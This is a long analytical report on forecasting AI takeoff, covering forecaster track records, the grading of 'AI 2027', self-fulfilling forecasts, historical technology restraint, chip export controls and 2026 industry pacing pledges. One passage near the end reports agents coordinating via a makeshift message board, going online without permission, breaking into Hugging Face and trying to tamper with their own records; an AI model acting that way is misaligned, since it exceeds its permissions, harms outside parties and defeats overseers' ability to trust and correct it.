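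Changing the amount of labour as well would give a more direct test. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and the experimenters increase labour tenfold without adding compute. Progress should be about 4.3 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, but only about 1.8 times as fast if it is 0.5. AI agents would make this test much easier to run, since an experimenter can start ten times as many agents in an afternoon but cannot hire ten times as many equally skilled people.

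Something like the nanoGPT speedrun would be a convenient test because it has fixed hardware and an agreed measure of success. But an improvement to a small model may not work on a large one, so the experimenters would have to try the winning ideas at larger scales and count only those that still helped. If few did, that would support the argument that scarce compute holds research back. Only a handful of companies have enough compute to run the larger tests near the frontier, and their results would be useful to others only if they included the kind of details that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

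## How well forecasters have done

Extending these measurements into 2027 means making a forecast, and people have been forecasting AI progress for long enough to have a track record. On most of the questions that have been resolved, AI improved faster than they expected. They have been better at extending trends than at predicting when AI will reach particular milestones, although those dates are what someone preparing for a takeoff most needs to know.

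### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions. Some participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Thirty-eight questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

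| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models contributed to all four results, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.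 Experts may expect faster progress than outsiders do, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. They would be much less useful in a takeoff, when trends are expected to change.

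The tournament also showed almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views of the long-term risks. A good record on benchmarks therefore does little to help decide whose estimate of the danger to believe. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

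The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares some of its forecasts with what happened. He reports that most participants expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and predicted a score of 32 percent for the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent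 by September 2026.

Todd traces these errors to two mistakes. Many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. Todd also read benchmark scores too literally. While scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a small early gain can precede a very large one.

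One of the panel's best-known results is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It changed the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events, and the average answer was 23 percent. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and the rest a slower one would also answer 23 percent, while seeing no chance of a majority for "rapid".

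Heads of AI companies have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. Among the failures was a prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and some of the failed ones were only too early. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of merged code by May 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction precisely enough to check and judged it unlikely to come true.

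### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, which since 2016 has questioned people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061. AI Impacts reports that the 2022 answers put the date only two years earlier, at 2059.

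The forecast then moved 12 years earlier in a single year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2,778 researchers who responded in 2023, gives a 50 percent chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047 and a 10 percent chance that they will by 2027. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The forecast had barely changed over the previous six years, so it probably did not reflect progress very closely during that time.

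The same researchers did not expect all occupations to become fully automatable until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them at every occupation, and the 69-year gap between the two forecasts is very hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes it to the time needed for economic deployment, but the survey asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that framing affects answers, and says the group keeps every version of a question for that reason. A reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving a range instead of a median. It puts the chance that full automation will be feasible at 20 percent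 by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in late 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Even so, that round contains the survey's worst known miss. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, found by AI agents. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

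Surveys of researchers give later dates for AGI than other forecasting methods do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly put AGI in the 2030s, although their definitions vary. In a more recent survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

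### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, unlike a survey, made predictions specific enough to check month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has takeoff lasting from the start to the end of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, takeoff would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

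The 65 percent figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead raises the average to 75 percent. Some predictions were too high and others too low. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on a standard test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, above the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions only about a month late. Over the scenario's first five months, that delay amounts to about 83 percent of the predicted pace, so the result is closer to 65 percent than it sounds.

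The scenario did worst on AI's boost to the companies' own software research, the category that matters most for takeoff. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that this boost was only 17 percent of the predicted level, and that the overall grade came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the leading company. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall grade to about 75 percent in July.

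In November the AI Futures Project concluded that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, so within a year the scenario's least accurate prediction had turned out to be too cautious.

### The update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts roughly every quarter, which leaves a record of how they have changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

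By August the forecasts seemed to be settling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029.

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

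| Method | Central date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| AI's boost to software research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
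| Employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Every author's overall forecast was for a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of a TED-AI, which would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks, at 35 to 65 percent before 2028.

The dates in the table span about 16 months, but the uncertainty is greater than that because each date is the middle of a range, and the ranges are wider than the gaps between the dates. Most of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in the company's figures or in METR's reading of them would shift several dates at once.

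The earliest date needs particular care. The AI Futures Model runs many times with different inputs, and the first row uses only the runs that reproduced the new acceleration. Out of 1,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 40 would have an acceleration of 1.7 or more. The remaining runs match November's figure, but some may match it for the wrong reason. Requiring runs to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the predicted dates later.

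Those two figures also show how much depends on the estimate of Anthropic's pace. If Anthropic is moving at 1.3 times its historical rate, the low end of METR's range, and AI again accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.2. In that case nothing has changed since May, so there is no new acceleration to extrapolate. If the pace is 3 times the historical rate, the factor is about 2.1, and the dates forecast in the table may be too late.

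A result should also reduce confidence in a model that gave it such a low probability. Suppose someone was 90 percent sure of a model that gave the acceleration a 4 percent chance, and thought the alternatives gave it 30 percent. If the acceleration is real, that person should now be only about 55 percent sure of the model. The AI Futures Project looked for what had gone wrong in its own model but reached no strong conclusion. Its new dates therefore rest on better evidence about the present than its August dates did, but the model used to project from that evidence is now less trustworthy.

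### Forecasters who moved less

Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal pace for months, and a forecaster who took them seriously should have needed only a small correction in November. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, and warns that a plan that works only if the crisis comes that year is as bad as one that assumes it will come later.

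Other people changed their views a lot. Paul Christiano's case for gradual takeoff had influenced the field for years. According to Mowshowitz, he now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and has called for a pause. This does not necessarily contradict his older view, because he always allowed that a continuous takeoff could be fast.

Many sceptics doubt that AI progress will become explosive or that society will adopt AI quickly, and METR measured neither. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025. Nearly all expected AI to keep getting better at coding and mathematics, and eventually at AI development. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Both camps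 would expect the pace to double at one company along the way, so an academic who expects the gains to run out has little reason to change a forecast when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor also have little reason to change their forecast of decades, because it is about how fast society adopts AI.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which is easier to test. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but one could still come in 2027.

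### What has been predictable

Computing power has been the most predictable part of AI progress, because data centres take years to plan and build. *AI 2027* was mostly right about it, though outsiders can't be sure how large the AI companies' biggest training runs were. Trends that combine many results have also held up fairly well. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the rate implied by the *AI 2027* team's model, but at only 0.66 times the rate shown on an erroneous graph the team had published.

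Single benchmarks are harder to predict. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and FrontierMath and overestimated it on software repairs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on programming tasks with easily checked results now seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, whereas its author had expected it to be about four times as long. Even a forecaster who gets the average right may not know which abilities will come first, and that order determines how soon AI can take over research.

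Forecasts of when milestones will arrive have been the least reliable. They depend on an uncertain trend and an uncertain threshold, and a small change in either can move the date by years. For example, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, which removed about one and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

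The record on social effects is short and mixed. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They greatly underestimated revenue and slightly underestimated the use of AI at work, expecting AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when it actually assisted with 5.7 percent. Correctly predicting that most of the economy would carry on as before is weak evidence that anyone could predict when it would change.

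Takeoff forecasts are weakest on how much a given level of AI capability speeds up research. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that AI would roughly double the pace of research inside companies once it could handle tasks that take people six months, perhaps in early 2028. Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026, when no measured time horizon was near six months. METR tried to study this link directly with forecasters in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The study started from the premise that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that some economic models then predict years of progress in months. It treats the consequences of that acceleration as a separate subject for forecasting, which is necessary because a correct date for automated research would still leave its effects unknown. The 1,171 AI company employees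 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also agreed that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will accelerate progress.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about AI can affect what companies and governments do, and so affect whether it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of such effects in his 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it, as when a warning of disaster leads them to prevent it.

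In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Let p be the published probability of an event, and let f(p) be its actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p. When p is 0, f(p) cannot be lower than p, and when p is 1, f(p) cannot be higher. If reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response, then f(p) must equal p for at least one value of p from 0 to 1, and publishing that value gives a correct forecast.

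In the earlier example, a SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving next year if nobody slows development and a 10 percent chance if governments impose a strict limit. Suppose governments react to the forecast, so that the chance of a limit equals the published probability, p. The true chance of arrival is then f(p) = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.6 − 0.5p. If a forecaster ignores this reaction and publishes 60 percent, the alarm will cut the true chance to 30 percent. Publishing 30 percent instead would alarm governments less, and the true chance would be 45 percent. Only a forecast of 40 percent is correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

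The proof no longer applies if governments act only when the forecast reaches a threshold. Suppose they have agreed to impose the limit if the forecast is 50 percent or more, and to do nothing otherwise. Any forecast below 50 percent leaves the true chance at 60 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or more cuts it to 10 percent, so no published forecast can be right. A policy with a fixed threshold therefore works better if it is tied to something measured, such as the current pace of research, than to a public forecast.

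Even with continuous reactions, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose that optimism attracts investment, so that the chance of a SAR is 20 percent if the published forecast is 30 percent or lower, 70 percent if it is 60 percent or higher, and rises steadily in between. A forecast of 20, 45 or 70 percent would then be accurate once published. A forecaster who knew this could not use accuracy to choose between them, and the choice would affect whether the SAR arrived.

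## What past attempts to slow or redirect technology show

A forecast can affect when AI takes over AI research only if somebody can act on it. Some social scientists have doubted that anyone can do much to change when a technology arrives, because different people often invent the same thing at about the same time.

### Simultaneous invention and path dependence

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace arrived separately at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once the necessary knowledge exists and people want the result, someone will produce it. On this view, if one AI company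 stopped, another would soon build the same system.

A list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Suppose each possible discovery has one discoverer on average in a given period, with the actual number varying by chance. About 37 percent would then go unmade, 37 percent would have one discoverer and 26 percent would have two or more. That 26 percent could fill a long list, even though most of the discoveries made would have depended on one person. The psychologist Dean Simonton showed in 1979 that a chance model of this kind fits the historical counts fairly well.

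People who want to slow AI also care less about whether someone else would have made the same advance than about how much later it would have come. The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 discoveries that were made independently more than once. He found that only about a fifth happened within a year of each other, while about a third were ten or more years apart. A delay of a few years would not have prevented the telephone, but it is roughly what advocates of slowing AI want. However, the leading AI companies are months apart, so stopping one of them would delay AI very little.

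Inventors can also arrive at different versions of the same thing, and small early events can decide which version wins. Economists call this path dependence. The standard example, which Paul David gave in 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. It became entrenched in the late nineteenth century because typists learned the layout that employers had bought, and employers bought the layout that typists knew. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later found that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor, so the case shows that early choices can last, but not that QWERTY was a worse choice than the alternatives.

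W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model shows how chance can lock in a technology. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A ten points more than technology B, the other half value B ten points more than A, and each existing user of a technology adds one point to its value for everyone. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first each picks their favourite. Once B happens to lead by 11 users, everyone buys B from then on, even people who prefer A. A sponsor who had paid for the first 11 sales of A could have locked in A instead. Something similar may have happened with nuclear power. The US Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines, the same design was then the quickest to adapt for power stations, and it still dominates the industry.

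Simultaneous invention and path dependence therefore favor influencing a technology's form over preventing it altogether. Writing about AI, Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a related argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that technologies develop toward the uses that make money, and that regulation can change which uses do.

Path dependence favours acting early, when people know least about a technology's effects. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse and looking hard for signs of error, rather than relying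 on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a version of the dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. But companies now rely on AI to build AI, so slowing down would sacrifice much more than it would have in 2023.

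### Four attempts at restraint

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret about as early as anyone could. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he realised that each fission might release enough neutrons to cause more fissions, and he feared a German bomb. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish measurements of those neutrons. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, and the New York group that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi soon gave up on secrecy and published too. In late April, days after the French team estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

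Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. That summer American physicists began screening papers on fission, and journals recorded when they received each withheld paper so that its authors would not lose credit. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project came to depend on heavy water from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged.

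If Fermi had published, German physicists might have caught the mistake. Historians disagree about how much difference that would have made, since Germany never committed the industrial resources a bomb required. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on fission and warned Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. Secrecy did not slow the American project and may have affected only who finished first.

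In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the work could produce bacteria carrying new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. These precautions included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of funding in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the expected dangers failed to appear.

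The moratorium lasted about seven months, though the rules delayed some projects for longer. The rules also changed how people worked, because chemically synthesised genes faced lighter restrictions. This helped the start-up Genentech beat university teams to making human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Without any restraint, biologists would probably have done much the same experiments a little sooner. Nobody can show that the delay prevented an accident. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was secretly starting to apply the new methods to weapons.

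The Montreal Protocol had much larger effects. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but a global agreement came only after British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later tightened this to a near-total phase-out. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but came to support it as the company developed alternatives.

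Scientists understand atmospheric chemistry well enough to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065. Compliance with the protocol has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the rise was discovered.

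Restraint on heritable human gene editing, which changes embryos in ways that their descendants inherit, relies mostly on national laws and professional norms. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so anyway and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly allowed it. Without these rules there would probably have been more such births, but perhaps not many more, because the technique is still error-prone and most couples who carry a genetic disease can have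 embryos tested instead.

### Conditions for success, and how AI compares

Four features recur in explanations of why restraint works: few people have to agree, others can detect a breach, those who hold back have a substitute for what they give up, and rivalry is weak.

| Case | Who had to agree | How a breach would show | Substitute | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | A few laboratories | In print, too late to undo | Dated papers for later publication | Weak among the Allies, extreme with Germany |
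| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Through colleagues and journals, but not in secret programmes | Weakened bacteria and synthetic genes | Moderate |
| CFCs | A few large producers and their governments | In measurements of the air | Other refrigerants | Commercial, eased by trade rules |
| Heritable gene editing | Laboratories and clinics in many countries | Mostly when someone announces a birth | Embryo testing | Weak |

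Restraint did not depend on only a few groups having the technology, and it could fail even when few did. Only a few groups could measure fission neutrons in 1939, but one refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan to keep the results secret. Many clinics could try to edit embryos, but few have much to gain from it. How strong the incentive to defect was seems to have mattered more than how many people could defect.

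The small number of companies at the frontier makes AI somewhat easier to slow or redirect. A handful of American companies lead, and a few firms make nearly all the best chips. But many more developers follow close behind, which makes the task harder.

AI does worse on visibility. Outsiders can find a large data centre from satellite images or its electricity use, but they cannot see the research inside. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A government would want to detect such a change, but outsiders know of this one only because the company published it. Chan and colleagues found that the mandatory reporting rules either cover such internal work inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

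Nothing can replace a more capable general-purpose AI the way new refrigerants replaced CFCs. Customers could get much more out of existing models, and companies could build narrow systems for medicine or engineering, but these are only partial substitutes. Amodei's proposal resembles Asilomar more than Montreal in this respect, because he wants companies to keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. A company that expects the next model to bring in most of its future revenue will still see the delay as a loss.

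Rivalry is the biggest obstacle to slowing AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead regardless of the consequences "absurd" given the stakes, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a joint slowdown. The leader in AI may also gain a lasting military advantage, whereas a country that kept making refrigerants with CFCs gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators.

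A frightening event can temporarily weaken these incentives, as the ozone hole did. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Amodei gives this incident and the acceleration of AI research as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The ozone hole returned every spring, which kept up the pressure, but a company can fix the fault behind one incident and carry on.

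These comparisons deserve only moderate confidence, because the cases are not a random sample. Most failed attempts at restraint are forgotten. In 1899, for example, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers did not join when others renewed it in 1907, and cities were under air attack within a decade. The most complete successes may be missing too, since a technology abandoned early leaves little for historians to study. Some apparent restraint may be a lack of demand. With four conditions and only four cases, it is also easy to find some combination that fits.

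### The 2023 letter and the chip controls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading developer announced a pause and no government ordered one. The letter probably helped bring the risks to public attention, but it had no visible effect on the pace of AI development. Given the conditions above, it had little chance of bringing about a pause, since it offered companies no way to check on one another and no assurance that rivals would stop.

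Since October 2022, the United States has used legally binding export controls to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether a government can slow AI by limiting computing power.

The effect on hardware looks large. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money.

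The effect on AI models looks much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Up to 2024, the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the fourteenfold gap in data-centre computing power equals 20 to 23 months of growth, about seven times the gap between the models.

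The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI compared individual sites, but China may have a larger share of the world's total computing power than of its biggest data centres. Raschka compared publicly available models, but American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Benchmark scores can also overstate the abilities of models whose developers train for the tests. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

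Following is also easier than leading. Chinese developers can read published research, train their models on the output of American ones, and skip approaches that others have found useless. Some also bought advanced chips before the controls tightened, smuggled them in, or rented them abroad. These explanations imply that the lag would grow if American companies published less and the government enforced the controls better.

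The effect of the controls is hard to measure, partly because Washington changed the rules repeatedly, tightening them in 2023 and 2024 and later allowing sales of some chips that it had blocked. It is also impossible to observe how China would have done without them. Chinese companies might now be level with American ones or ahead of them, in which case a three-month lag would be a considerable achievement. The controls may also have pushed Huawei to improve faster. They probably affected who leads more than how fast the frontier moves, since American companies could still buy all the chips they could afford.

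China's lag limits how much American companies can slow down by themselves. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A three-month lead would fall far short of the extra year or two he hopes for. The shortfall might shrink somewhat, because followers who learn from the leaders would slow down with them. To gain the remaining time, the United States would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China.

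### What the companies promised in September 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). They did not promise to slow down themselves, and they acknowledged that slowing down alone was not viable for any laboratory, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. On September 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had become the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in some advanced training.

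In an essay published on September 12, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so they can check safety practices and report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

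The responses that day were warm but mostly vague. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Neither made a specific commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and pledged to match Anthropic on evaluators. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise people would know the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation.

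On September 29 the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and none of its layers restricts how fast capabilities may grow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and OpenAI launched a series of more autonomous products the same day (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

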